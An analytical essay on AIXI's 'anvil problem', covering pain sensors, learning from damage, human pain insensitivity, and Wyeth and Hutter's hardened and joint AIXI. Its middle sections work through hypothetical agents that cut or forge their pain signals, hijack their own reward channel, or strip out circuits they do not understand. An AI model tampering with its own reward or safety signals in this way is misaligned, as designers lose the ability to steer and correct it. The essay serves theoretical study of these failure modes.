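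Xia also suggests raising AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body breaks. Bensinger replies that if the fear is strong enough to stop AIXI from testing this belief, it may spread to harmless things, and if it is not, tests will weaken it. But surviving a test would not by itself refute the belief, because no test that the robot survives can show what follows its destruction. Bensinger also points out that AIXI might still learn enough about its makers to find a better explanation, namely that they put it in an unpleasant simulation for a while and then let it out.

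### Sensors, and whether the agent would disable them

Bensinger's remaining objection is that AIXI would notice somebody's hands moving towards the button before each punishment. It would suspect that there would be no punishment without the hands, test this when it was alone, and find that it was right. What it had learnt about cliffs under supervision would then not keep it away from a cliff edge when nobody was there to press the button.

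Built-in sensors remove this problem while they work, because they go wherever the robot goes. They also make the robot less dependent on its programmers' foresight, since a strain gauge registers an overloaded joint whether or not anybody predicted the cause. But the designers still choose what to measure, and a robot that senses only heat and pressure gets no warning of a magnet that corrupts its memory. Bensinger says that punishing AIXI for tampering with its memories may teach it little if the tampering makes it forget. Xia would punish it for getting close to tampering, which again requires somebody to know in advance what "close" means.

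The other two objections still apply. A sensor on the case would register the anvil only at the moment of impact, and a small punishment would be no larger if a sensor triggered it instead of a button.

An agent with pain sensors may also gain reward by disabling them. Suppose pain subtracts an average of 0.05 per step from a robot that would otherwise earn 0.5. If cutting the pain wire takes 20 steps in which it earns nothing, the robot loses 9 and then saves 0.05 on each of the remaining 9,980 steps, for a net gain of 490. An agent that avoided damage only because of the pain has no reason to leave the wire alone, though one that valued its hardware might. The first agent avoided damage because it accurately predicted the sensor's signal, and after the cut it will just as accurately predict that damage produces no pain signal.

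The designers could treat a silent sensor as maximum pain, so that a robot that cut the wire would lose all its reward until somebody repaired the wire. The robot would then have to forge a signal indicating no damage, which is harder, but AIXI is supposed to be extremely capable. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, citing Ring and Orseau, states that AIXI will eventually degenerate into reward hijacking, which means taking control of its own reward signal. Wyeth thought that if the standard AIXI grew powerful enough to plan around its pain signals, it would probably destroy itself because it would fail to protect its brain.

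Hijacking its reward signal could also make the robot more careful. If it gave itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, the treasure it hoped to find at the bottom of the cliff would add nothing, and even a tiny chance of losing its reward would stop it from jumping. The danger comes earlier, when the agent reaches into the wiring with a tool without knowing what its computer is for.

### People who cannot feel pain

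Critics have challenged Hutter's point that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. One replied that these people felt pain when they damaged their bodies, whatever they believed, and asked what AIXI has in place of pain. Another said that nobody can cite humans as proof that an agent can solve the anvil problem without hard-wired pain until they show that humans do.

People born unable to perceive pain provide a partial test. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) describes the condition as extremely rare. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, people with it can tell hot from cold but do not sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. In AIXI's terms, many of them receive the observation without the drop in reward.

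Brand (1993) opens *Pain the Gift Nobody Wants* with a four-year-old patient called Tanya. In passages quoted in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, her mother once found her painting red swirls with the blood from a fingertip she had bitten off. Burns and bites gave her a tingling she rather enjoyed, especially when it upset the adults. She laughed when she was smacked, and she could make her parents give in by raising a finger to her teeth. By the age of 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Her case fits the second premise of Xia's reply well, since a sensation that carries no penalty does not deter.

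Other reports describe the same pattern. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on a nine-year-old girl and her younger brother, attributes many of the wounds of people with the condition to curiosity, the motive Yudkowsky gave AIXI. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* covers ten patients at two Paris hospitals, six of them with congenital insensitivity to pain, and notes that such injuries usually follow minor knocks and go unrecognised. Miss C., whose case the *Backstop* essay also quotes, damaged her knees, hips and spine. Her surgeon blamed the damage on the lack of pain to protect her joints, and she apparently never shifted her weight when standing or turned over in her sleep. Few programmers would think to press a punishment button when a robot stood still, so her case is a strong argument for built-in sensors.

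The evidence that people die from being unable to feel pain is weaker than the evidence that they injure themselves because of it. The Star's *Being unable to feel pain is not a good thing* (2022) reports a belief that the condition seems so rare because most people born with it die before adulthood. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information says more cautiously that people who cannot feel pain may have shorter lives. Woods has said that many of the male patients he worked with in Britain were dead by their late twenties after doing absurdly dangerous things. In Pakistan, a boy who walked on hot coals and put knives through his arms as a street performer died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

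The most definite figure for early deaths comes from a related disorder in which patients also cannot sweat. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites earlier observations that nearly 20% of affected children died before the age of three. Overheating can also kill these children, so the lack of pain may not explain all of those deaths. Survival has since improved considerably with early diagnosis and close monitoring.

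Leprosy can deaden the nerves of adults who already know what fire and broken bones do, so it lets us separate the effects of lacking pain from those of a child's ignorance. The International Leprosy Association credits Brand, a hand surgeon, with the idea that patients lose fingers and toes because injuries that pain would have warned them about become infected. He watched one patient tuck his crutches under his arm and run on a dislocated ankle to get near the front of a queue. The end of the leg bone had broken through the skin, and Brand had to amputate below the knee.

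Brand spent years trying to build a substitute for pain. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* summarises his account of gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits. When the system gave electric shocks instead, they switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. The essay concludes that pain works because we cannot turn it off at will.

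This counts against Hutter's analogy if he means that a belief in souls is harmless by itself. It also counts against relying on true beliefs alone, since Brand's patients knew they had bodies and could lose them. Wyeth replied that Hutter probably wasn't thinking of people who feel no pain, and agreed that building in something like pain seems wise. He added that a sufficiently smart agent, single-minded about its goal, would not injure itself in these ways even without pain sensors. His argument holds for the patients with the gloves, who accepted future damage for a small convenience. AIXI with a long horizon would not make that choice if it foresaw the damage, but it would also have less reason than the patients did to switch the pain back on.

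In the comments under Bensinger's dialogue, one reader argued that pain is imperfect but good enough to train most people out of suicidal stupidity, and that a foolish AIXI would only waste money. Bensinger replied that pain does not stop people from texting while driving. He said that when people do not reason about death themselves, they rely on protections that evolution designed, and that a Cartesian machine would need its makers to supply such protections. The reader found this acceptable because people already tolerate some risk of accidents when removing it would cost too much. The two disagree more about how much supervision a supposedly ideal agent should need than about how well pain works.

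### Believers in an afterlife

People who believe in an afterlife still wear helmets, though they might seem to be in AIXI's position. One commenter under the dialogue said that AIXI merely doesn't believe its inputs can stop, and that the vast majority of people seemed to him not to believe it either. The commenter who made the point about helmets thought that even religious suicide attackers generally have political or personal motives, such as raising their families' status.

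A third commenter disagreed. He argued that humans can consider suicide, and that it is rare because evolution selected heavily against it and because physical, psychological and social checks hold people back. He recalled a news story, which he warned might be unreliable, about a fraudster who persuaded unhappy people to give away their wealth and kill themselves in the belief that they would wake up in another body. Someone else pointed out that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide and threaten those who commit it with a worse place. The man who had mentioned helmets replied that a ban on suicide does not explain why people take such precautions. He thought the ban exists to reconcile people's stated belief that death is good with the belief they act on, that it is bad.

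His last point is persuasive about people, but it makes them a poor model for AIXI. If believers privately act as though death were final, we can't infer anything from their safety about an agent that really expects to go on existing. Even if their belief is sincere, pain, inherited fears or a religious threat of punishment might be keeping them safe.

Bensinger uses the same people to argue the opposite. Some of them think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that complete destruction of the brain sets it free, even though they, unlike AIXI, can conceive of death as an end. He suggests that AIXI might also expect to keep influencing the world after losing its body, perhaps by lifting heavier objects by telepathy.

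This shows that an agent can avoid every lesser injury and still seek destruction, but not that AIXI would think destruction likely to raise its reward. A program in which reward falls steadily with damage and then rises sharply at destruction probably needs extra bits to describe the rise, which lowers its starting weight. Even so, if the robot had 10,000 steps left and expected no punishment or chance of death, a 0.1% probability of reward rising to 1 per step would add 5 to its expected total reward. Whether it jumps would then depend on whether its pain signals have taught it to expect a loss of more than 5 on the way down.

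## Learning from damage to sensors and limbs

A robot can also learn from damage itself. If a blow darkens one of its cameras or slows one of its arms, it collects less reward afterwards, even without a pain sensor. The second reply to the anvil objection builds on this. When a certain machine suffers small, survivable damage, the agent finds that it can see or do less and so collects less reward, and it learns that the machine matters. It then infers that destroying the whole machine would reduce its reward more than any of the partial damage did, so it keeps the anvil away.

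This requires more of the agent than pain signals do, because the agent has to work out how its reward depends on its hardware. But it could protect the agent from dangers its designers never thought of. For example, a robot that knows its arm stops working when a certain fuse fails has a reason to protect that fuse from magnets, acid and anvils.

### Experiments the agent can survive

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia wants engineers to make "just-barely-safe" changes to AIXI's hardware in a controlled environment. They might hold a magnet against fuse number 32 and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. After enough of these lessons, she says, AIXI will have a correct model of its hardware. She would also have a scanner report the state of each of AIXI's transistors as a 0 or a 1, so that AIXI could observe its own circuits as well as the room.

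AIXI's definition allows most of this. A program in which the arm moves at half speed whenever a magnet touches the fuse is an ordinary computable environment. One of the anonymous AIXI specialists said the same holds for stranger faults. If the wiring changes so that the command for the left arm moves the right arm, AIXI sees the wrong arm move and adopts a program that predicts it.

AIXI could learn about its sensors in a similar way. A commenter under Bensinger's dialogue imagined AIXI holding a magnifying glass in front of its camera. The picture turns upside down, but AIXI finds that gravity hasn't changed and the lights are still overhead, so it concludes that the glass flips the image. AIXI could likewise learn about the camera from a dead patch on the camera's sensor.

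In an earlier forum exchange, a participant extended the idea to the computer running the agent. He argued that an AIXI running on a laptop would eventually notice the laptop, tamper with it, and find that flipping a certain bit makes it see blue. It would then conclude that the laptop was itself and that an anvil would destroy it. A critic replied that AIXI cannot represent anything as itself. The participant then dropped the word "itself" and argued that AIXI only has to find the bit that records its reward, because it would protect that bit and therefore the laptop around it. He said that if new research showed that intelligence resided in the leg, he would guard his leg at all costs, without needing introspection to see why.

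Bensinger says that AIXI would be "unusually bad" at working out for itself not to destroy its motor or its robot body. That seems wrong if the agent can practise, because it survives the loss of an arm and sees what follows. His objection is stronger about the computer. No matter how accurate the scanner's readings are, AIXI keeps predicting that its future actions will come from updating on its present memories, because this assumption is built into its equation.

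### What the agent's own camera can show it

Hutter's answer is that AIXI will model its hardware by watching itself through its camera. In Wyeth's account, AIXI may find no pattern in its own action bits but will find patterns in their visible results, so it will model its hardware, "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is the computer in the metal case. By watching its arms, AIXI can learn that they stop when somebody pulls a cable out of the case, but it can't tell whether the case produces the commands or passes them on.

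A closer look at the computer might even do harm. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes an agent like AIXI in an indestructible box, and compares a program that overrides physics at the output wire with one that ignores the agent's actions. By the essay's estimate, the second program is about 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets almost all the probability.

The shorter program still can't affect the agent's choices, but the essay argues that the override program would not determine them either, because many odd programs lie between the two in length. In one of them, the agent's actions have no effect unless it outputs a particular 19-bit string, which brings a large reward. The agent might try that string, get no reward, and move on to a program with a different string. It would behave erratically even though no anvil could hurt it.

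A computable approximation of AIXI might escape this. At almost every step it can check that its chosen action appears on the output wire, but it has time to recompute the physics of its own processor for only a few steps. The override program is therefore much better tested. According to the essay, this advantage mostly disappears once the agent can watch the operations that lead up to its outputs, for example through a camera inside the case.

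Wyeth objected in a comment that AIXI's complexity penalty does not apply to its actions, and that programs which compute the actions for themselves should cancel out when AIXI compares its options. They do cancel if they ignore its actions, but programs that change the reward after a special string do not. Another commenter thought those would cancel too, because each program that adds reward after a string is matched by one that subtracts it. This would require a very exact balance, and the balance fails for a robot near the bottom of its reward scale, which has more to gain than to lose. The camera reply is most convincing for arms and cables, which the agent could survive losing anyway.

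### From three lost arms to total destruction

Suppose a robot has four arms and earns a reward of 1 per step for each working arm. It loses three arms, one at a time, and its reward falls from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. It now has to predict what would happen if an anvil crushed the rest of it, including its last arm and its computer.

The "release" program below quantifies Bensinger's suggestion that AIXI might expect to keep influencing the world "by a different route" without its body. In "nothing left", the last loss sets the reward to 0 permanently, and in "floor", the reward never falls below 1.

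| What the robot has left | "Nothing left" | "Floor" | "Release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four arms | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two arms | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, not even the computer | 0 | 1 | 6 |

All three programs predicted the robot's losses perfectly, so the losses have not changed their relative odds.

The losses still help the defenders, because they rule out programs in which damage makes no difference. The robot at the cliff expected its usual reward to continue after a jump, so a 1% chance of treasure was enough to tempt it. The robot with one arm has reason to expect that the anvil would reduce its reward. If only "nothing left" and "release" were possible, and "release" had probability w, the anvil would have an expected reward of 6w per step, compared with 1 for staying away. The robot would avoid the anvil unless w was above 1/6. The number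 of steps left doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides. If "release" takes 10 extra bits to describe, w is only about 1/1,000.

Adding "floor" changes little. Suppose the robot gives "floor" a probability of 90%, "nothing left" 9% and "release" 1%. The anvil is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.96 per step, which is still less than 1, so the robot keeps away even though it thinks the anvil would probably leave it no worse off. In general, it keeps away as long as "nothing left" is more than five times as probable as "release".

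Tyrrell McAllister, a commenter under the dialogue, pressed Bensinger on the same step. McAllister wrote that AIXI cannot experience dying, but it can gather evidence that damage to a particular body makes it less able to affect the world. McAllister argued that people who believe complete brain damage frees the mind are far more confident than their evidence warrants, and that an ideal reasoner should weigh that evidence better. McAllister asked why AIXI would not come to fear becoming a disembodied spirit, unable to influence the world as it wanted, instead of hoping for a better place.

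The arithmetic supports McAllister as long as "release" is the longer program. Another commenter, Cyan, argued that it must be, because a program with a special prediction for the moment AIXI smashes itself has to single out the piece of the universe that runs AIXI. itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI takes seriously already singles out that piece, since it has to specify where the actions go in and where the percepts come out. If so, a special prediction about the computer running AIXI may add fewer bits than Cyan supposed.

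A program might predict the robot's reward by reading the electric field at the points in space where the capacitors that store it are located. A forum participant pointed out that those points still have an electric field after the capacitors are destroyed, so the program would still predict a reward. If it predicts a field that reads as 0, AIXI will avoid the anvil as if it expected to die. If it predicts static that averages a reward of 2, a robot with four arms still has a reason to avoid the anvil, but a robot with one arm would gain by dropping the anvil on itself. The same participant expected an agent with very low rewards to favour its own destruction, because it would expect to do better under almost any other model. Damage that teaches the robot about its body therefore also weakens its reason to avoid destruction, because it lowers the robot's reward.

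Engineers could repair the robot's arms after each lesson, but then the robot would learn that lost arms come back. Xia says that a reasoner like AIXI, shown the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, should expect a 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees but replies that AIXI's history before a cliff jump will not look so tidy. Deliberate experiments could produce a tidy sequence, but only if the engineers left some of the damage in place.

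### Tests that stop short of destruction

Some experiments could count against "release" without destroying the robot. The engineers could unplug all four arms and leave the camera and the computer running. If the robot tried to lift a block and the block did not move, AIXI would discard every program in which losing its arms set it free. The engineers could then also disconnect the camera and the reward sensor for 50 steps, which would show AIXI whether a dead wire registers as zero or as static.

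They could also switch off the computer for an hour, but AIXI might wrongly learn that stopping the computer is harmless. It receives no percepts while it is off, so it sees the clock on the wall jump forward. It adds up reward by the step and has missed no steps, so the power cut will seem harmful only if its reward is lower afterwards. Every power cut in its memory has also ended with a restart.

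One commenter under the dialogue suggested using these jumps by teaching AIXI that time skips forward until the power returns, and giving it a prior in which the universe ends after a certain time. AIXI would expect a smashed machine never to be repaired, so it would expect the anvil to take it straight to the end of the universe. This is ingenious, but AIXI would fear the anvil because of the prior it was given, since the power cuts teach it only that time can skip forward.

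These tests can't distinguish "nothing left" from a version of "release" in which only destroying the computer frees the agent. Both predict the same results for unplugged arms, dead wires and power cuts, so the odds between them don't change from the prior.

### Losing one site at a time

In an example from itaibn0, AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. When one machine is lost, AIXI receives blanks from that place and can no longer act there. If each site earns a reward of 1, the figures are the same as for the four arms. But AIXI has better grounds for extrapolating to the loss of its last computer, because it has already seen the loss of similar ones.

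A sceptic called lmm accepted that AIXI would learn that destroying a particular building in New York turned its view of New York black and stopped its machinery there, but asked why it would care. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that even a naturalized agent would have no reason to mind losing the sites if the loss did not make its goals harder to achieve. That is right about AIXI's motive, since AIXI values a site exactly as much as the site adds to its reward.

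The example works less well when any one of four machines can do all the work. The reward stays at 4 as the first three fail, and the simplest extrapolation is that the fourth is equally dispensable. A naturalized agent that understood what the machines were for would guard the last one carefully. AIXI would do so only if it gave enough weight to a program in which the work needs at least one machine, and the failures so far fit that program no better than a simpler one in which the machines don't matter. Engineers often give important computers backup parts, so this could easily happen in practice.

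Even without backups, every loss in the example except the last leaves another machine to register the blank. The example also assumes that the connections between the sites never fail. If somebody cut them, AIXI would split into several agents, and itaibn0 was not sure that these could learn to behave sensibly.

### A tool the agent cannot do without

Another commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI finding a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs tend to match its own exactly. AIXI might suspect that BRAIN causes everything AIXI seems to do in the world. To test this, it could make a trivial change to BRAIN when little was at stake, so that BRAIN's output differed from its own. It would not drop an anvil on BRAIN, because that would be very harmful if the suspicion were correct. After confirming the suspicion, it might start improving BRAIN's hardware.

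Bensinger called this a reasonable scenario but said that BRAIN would "always be just a tool", like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. He said AIXI would never expect a change to BRAIN to destroy its own inputs, outputs or functioning, and that people experiment much more carefully on what they think is themselves than on a useful toy. dankane replied that AIXI might not expect its inputs and outputs to end, but would still expect its outputs to stop affecting its inputs, which seemed reason enough to be careful.

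dankane has the better argument about the anvil. A diver takes good care of his air hose even though he does not think it is part of his body. If the four-armed robot has 10,000 steps left at a reward of 4 each, and believes all of that reward depends on BRAIN, then BRAIN is worth 40,000 to it. A naturalized robot with the same goal would value its own survival equally. AIXI would have no reason to treat BRAIN carelessly if it knew there was no substitute, even though the word "tool" suggests something replaceable, like a shovel. itaibn0 argued similarly that an ally which always passed on the truth and did what AIXI asked would deserve the same treatment as a part of AIXI.

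This depends on AIXI getting a clear result from its test. BRAIN computes AIXI's choices, so a change to BRAIN might alter both the choice and the output, and AIXI would see no mismatch between them. Wyeth designed his modified AIXI to detect this kind of interference.

### Where a tool and a self come apart

Valuing the computer as a tool does not protect AIXI from damage that leaves the computer running but changes how AIXI reasons. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI takes its policy as fixed, so it plans as though it will always remember its whole history and choose well. Suppose a robot knows which of two doors leads to a reward of 100, while the other leads to nothing. Somebody offers it a job with a reward of 10, but doing the job means passing through a magnetic field that will wipe its memory of the doors. AIXI expects 110 from doing the job and then choosing the right door. But it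 will have to guess, so it will get 60 on average, less than the 100 it would get by refusing the job. Valuing the computer gives AIXI no reason to refuse, because the computer works throughout.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that would make it refuse. The commenter V_V described programs that follow AIXI's actions up to a certain step and then hand control to a subroutine called AGENT, which is part of the simulated world. If AIXI believed that AGENT would choose the door, it would foresee the bad guess and protect AGENT's memory. But such a program needs extra bits to specify when control passes, and until then it can make the same predictions as a program that always follows AIXI's actions. V_V thought people learn to give such ideas enough weight through innate priors and tutoring, and that AIXI might need something similar.

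Practice with memory damage may fail because the damage can erase the evidence. Suppose a magnet lowers the robot's reward from 4 to 1 and also overwrites the record of its earlier rewards with 1s. The record then shows no drop. Since AIXI treats its record as what really happened, it discards every program that predicted a 4, including the true one. A written log outside the robot would still show the 4s, but AIXI would have to explain it with a program in which the reward had always been 1 and the log was wrong. Engineers can choose kinds of damage that leave the record intact, but those lessons would not prepare AIXI for damage that alters it.

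The last difficulty is damage unlike anything the agent has tried. A participant in the early forum debate argued that AIXI might become more dangerous to itself as it learnt more about its hardware. AIXI might model its actions as starting at the processor's output pins, with no earlier cause. The circuits behind the pins would then seem to use power, give off heat and risk a short circuit without doing anything useful. An engineer who found a useless, noisy component wired up beside vital ones would remove it. On this view, AIXI would never drop an anvil on the computer, because it needs the pins, but it might carefully remove the circuits that compute its actions.

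His opponent replied that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so every computable agent must treat part of itself as a black box, and a sensible agent would leave alone whatever it did not understand. The first participant answered that the agent would still have to know which actions interfere with the box, which is not always obvious, even for an action like moving to another place. He added that the agent might also misread the results, mistaking a faster processor for a slower world.

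Xia's magnet would not settle this disagreement, because a fuse that slows an arm lies between the pins and the arm, and AIXI already models that part correctly. To settle it, the engineers would have to disturb the circuits behind the pins, and AIXI would have to recognise that the resulting action was not the one it would have chosen.

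## A version of AIXI that notices interference with its own actions

AIXI's definition leaves open what it does after an action it would never have picked, and whether it could recognise such an action depends on that detail. Wyeth came across the gap while arguing with Hutter about the anvil. Surgeons can put electrodes in a person's brain, watch the person's behaviour change and conclude that thought is physical, and Wyeth wondered whether the same kind of experiment would teach AIXI the same thing. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before they realised that each was assuming a slightly different rule for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

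The standard definition makes AIXI the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what it does after every history it could produce without interference. If its best first move is to sort a block, the definition determines its second move after sorting a block but not after throwing one, because a policy that never throws blocks has the same expected reward whatever it would do after throwing one.

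The missing rule usually doesn't matter, but it does when something interferes with the computer and changes the action on its way out. Wyeth calls this action corruption.

### The clumsy friend

The obvious way to fill the gap is to let AIXI take its record of past actions as given and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game, seeing both the buttons and the screen, and then taking over the controller. AIXI can learn from the friend's bad moves what those buttons do, but not why anyone pressed them.

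In an invented example, a robot has two levers. Moving the left lever earns a reward of 1, moving the right one earns 0, and a camera shows which lever has moved. When somebody holds a magnet against the robot's metal case, the command "left" comes out of the computer as "right", and "right" comes out as "left". The robot's log records the command that came out, after any swap. AIXI is considering two programs. In "ordinary levers", the lever named by the action always moves. "Reversing magnet" is the same except that the other lever moves while the magnet is in place. It is 10 bits longer, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of "ordinary levers".

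With the magnet in place, the robot chooses left. The log records "right", the camera shows the right lever moving, and the reward is 0. "Ordinary levers" predicted this for the action "right". "Reversing magnet" predicted that the left lever would move, so AIXI discards it, even though that program would have helped. The robot chooses left again, and will get no reward for as long as the magnet stays. More data cannot help, because everything the robot believes about the actions in its log is true.

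### Recomputing the past

Wyeth's alternative is for the agent to ignore the log and work out what it would have done. An agent that breaks ties in a fixed way always makes the same choice after the same history, so it can reconstruct its choices from its percepts alone. Write e₁, e₂, … for the percepts and a*₁, a*₂, … for the reconstructed actions. Then

a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ a*₂e₂ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

The agent finds a*₁ first, uses it with e₁ to find a*₂, and continues this way to the present. It then acts as AIXI would if the reconstructed history were the real one. Wyeth, who credits the idea to himself and Hutter, now calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. Repeating the whole calculation at step t makes an approximation slower by a factor of about t, but the agent is no more uncomputable than AIXI.

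In the lever example, the hardened robot also chooses left at the first step and sees the right lever move. But it reconstructs its action as "left", so "reversing magnet" predicted the observation correctly and "ordinary levers" did not. This one observation overturns odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "ordinary levers". From then on, the robot chooses right whenever it sees the magnet.

| Step | Magnet | Plain AIXI: choice, lever moved, reward | Hardened AIXI: choice, lever moved, reward |
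|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the case | Left, right, 0 | Left, right, 0 |
| 2 | On the case | Left, right, 0 | Right, left, 1 |
| 3 | On the case | Left, right, 0 | Right, left, 1 |
| 4 | Removed | Left, left, 1 | Left, left, 1 |

Wyeth thinks people resemble the hardened agent more than the plain one. We remember seeing our hands pick things up and hearing ourselves speak, and those memories are part of our percepts. He suspects that we have no separate record of our decisions and reconstruct them when asked, though he admits that his argument for this is far from rigorous.

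### What the theorem proves

To state the result in general, let f be a corruption function. It gives the probability that the action a′ comes out when the agent has chosen a, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For the magnet, f gives probability 1 to "right" when the choice is "left". Now take any environment μ and move the interference inside it. The extended environment μ_f accepts the agent's chosen actions, corrupts them according to f, passes the results to μ and returns the percepts. In symbols,

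μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) × f(a′₁ | a₁) × … × f(a′ₜ | aₜ)

The sum runs over every sequence of actions that might have resulted, and the double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment receives. I omit f's dependence on earlier events to keep the formula short.

Wyeth proves that hardened AIXI in μ, with f corrupting its actions, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI in μ_f with its actions intact. The two therefore have the same expected reward. This holds because hardened AIXI ignores what came out of the computer, so its choice at each step depends only on the percepts so far and matches the choice ordinary AIXI would make after the same percepts. In both cases, f then corrupts that choice and μ responds to the result. If the magnet worked only 80% of the time, both agents would choose left at the first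 step and see the right lever move with probability 0.8.

The theorem does not require the agent to see its own actions. If the camera were off, the robot's only clue to the swap would be a reward of 0 instead of 1. A corollary covers the case where the percepts do show which action actually occurred, as if AIXI could watch itself in a mirror. In that case, hardened AIXI loses nothing by ignoring its log, because the percepts contain the same information. μ_f then becomes an environment that visibly alters the agent's actions.

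The anonymous specialist said that AIXI could learn about swapped arms. That is true when the fault is in the wiring between the computer and the arm, because AIXI's record still contains the action it chose. But plain AIXI can't learn about the swap when the fault is inside the computer and the record contains the altered action, as the lever example shows. The specialist had also suggested thinking of AIXI as a policy fixed at the start and then followed, and hardened AIXI is a way to make that description accurate.

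The specialist also said that neither AIXI nor any computable agent could understand interference that followed no computable rule. That limit applies here too. The expected rewards are equal for any f, but AIXI can learn μ_f only if μ_f is in its hypothesis class, which is why Wyeth claims only that his agent deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" means as well as AIXI would do in μ_f, and AIXI is not guaranteed to do well there if μ_f contains something fatal.

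### From the magnet to the anvil

The theorem therefore means that hardened AIXI can describe the danger of the anvil, which AIXI cannot, although it might still fail to avoid it, as any learner might. Hardened AIXI can consider a program in which its arms hang limp whatever it chooses once the anvil has fallen. It would predict paralysis, with percepts still arriving, whereas a naturalized agent would predict that it would cease to exist.

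For most robots the difference is harmless, since a paralysed robot sorts no blocks and earns no reward. It would matter if the reward counted every block sorted in the room and a second robot was also sorting. Hardened AIXI might then expect to lie paralysed under the anvil and collect half its usual reward forever, when it would actually collect nothing.

Wyeth argues informally, building on the theorem, that hardened AIXI would avoid the anvil. Before giving the agent powerful limbs, engineers would let it gather data about the outside world, and they would tamper with its computer without destroying it. The tampering would alter the agent's actions in ways that follow the laws of physics. An environment μ_f in which the same physics governs both the room and the interference would therefore gain weight, because f takes few extra bits to describe once μ contains the physics. The agent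 would predict from those laws that an anvil would permanently corrupt its actions, perhaps with a reward of 0 from then on, so it would keep the anvil away.

This improves on the magnet lessons in Bensinger's dialogue because it reaches the circuits that compute the choices as well as those that carry them out. But the agent still has to guess about permanent corruption, because all the corruption it has experienced ended when the engineers stopped tampering. A program in which corruption lasts only while something is touching the case fits all of that experience, and it predicts that the robot will recover once someone lifts the anvil off.

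The data about the outside world are meant to address this. A robot that has seen crushed cups stay crushed has a reason to expect the same of crushed circuits, if the same laws govern both. A program that makes an exception for the circuits needs extra bits to specify it. I find this more convincing than the earlier argument from lost arms, though nobody knows how many extra bits the exception needs, and Wyeth offers no bound.

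The theorem also assumes that interference affects only the agent's output. The percepts in memory and the reconstruction of past choices must both be accurate, but in a real machine the reconstruction would run on the same circuits that the magnet is disturbing. If the magnet also rewrote the record of past rewards, hardened AIXI would reconstruct its choices from a false history and might find no mismatch.

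### Free will and the passive observer

An agent that studied its own computer for long enough might still conclude, as in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, that physics explains all its visible actions and that its choices have no effect.

Wyeth replies that physics would be a poor predictor of those actions. No program in AIXI's hypothesis class can simulate AIXI completely, so a physical model of the computer would always be somewhat uncertain about what it does next. The reconstructed actions are certain to match the visible ones whenever nobody is interfering. Wyeth concludes that the agent believes it has free will exactly when it does, because the hypothesis that AIXI's choices matter gains probability during normal operation and loses it during tampering.

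How fast this works depends on how well the physical account predicts the agent's actions. The essay gave the program that ignores the agent's choices a head start of about 10,000 bits. If that program gives each actual action a probability of 1/2, it loses one bit per step and uses up its head start in 10,000 steps. If it gives each action 99%, it loses about 0.0145 bits per step, and the head start lasts about 690,000 steps. Wyeth denies that the program has any head start as long as the visible actions match the chosen ones.

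His reply relies on the machine choosing what AIXI would choose. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, and its approximation would improve with more computing time. After an upgrade, it would find that it would no longer choose some of its earlier actions, and it might attribute the difference to interference. It might then conclude that extra computing power reduces interference and seek more. Wyeth thinks this is possible under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it, because the approximations may not converge smoothly. A commenter told him that an agent can foresee the effects of losing computing power much more easily than the effects of gaining a great deal. He agreed that the question of large gains is open, but only losses matter for the anvil problem.

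Hardened AIXI may also need interference to learn that it is part of the universe. Wyeth says that it perhaps cannot consider this possibility just from observing that computers exist, and that he knows of no case where this would be a practical defect. A robot whose makers never tampered with it seems to be such a case. A naturalized robot could read in a manual that the metal case holds its computer and then stay away from the case. Hardened AIXI could learn from the same manual what the case is made of, but it would have no mismatches from which to connect the case with its own choices.

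### Predicting actions as well as percepts

Another approach is to have the universal prior predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this modified agent joint AIXI. When their paper appeared, Wyeth said he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent (one that is part of its own environment) and had not found one.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs predict the same percepts, but the first treats each choice between the levers as a coin toss and the second predicts the choices correctly by simulating the circuits in the case. Ordinary AIXI learns nothing from its choices about which program is right. For joint AIXI, each choice doubles the odds of the second program over the first, so 20 choices multiply them by about a million. Joint AIXI could therefore come to suspect that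 the case produces its actions even if nobody had ever touched the case, which hardened AIXI could not do.

In joint AIXI, however, a program can gain weight by predicting actions well even if it predicts percepts badly. Joint AIXI can therefore fail in the environment that returns each action as the next percept. Along certain uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole series of true percepts falls towards 0. The probability ordinary AIXI gives stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its programs is the copying rule itself and nothing the agent does can lower that program's weight.

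Rescaling the probabilities fixes this problem in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it would work in random ones. They think the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to keep actions out of the prediction.

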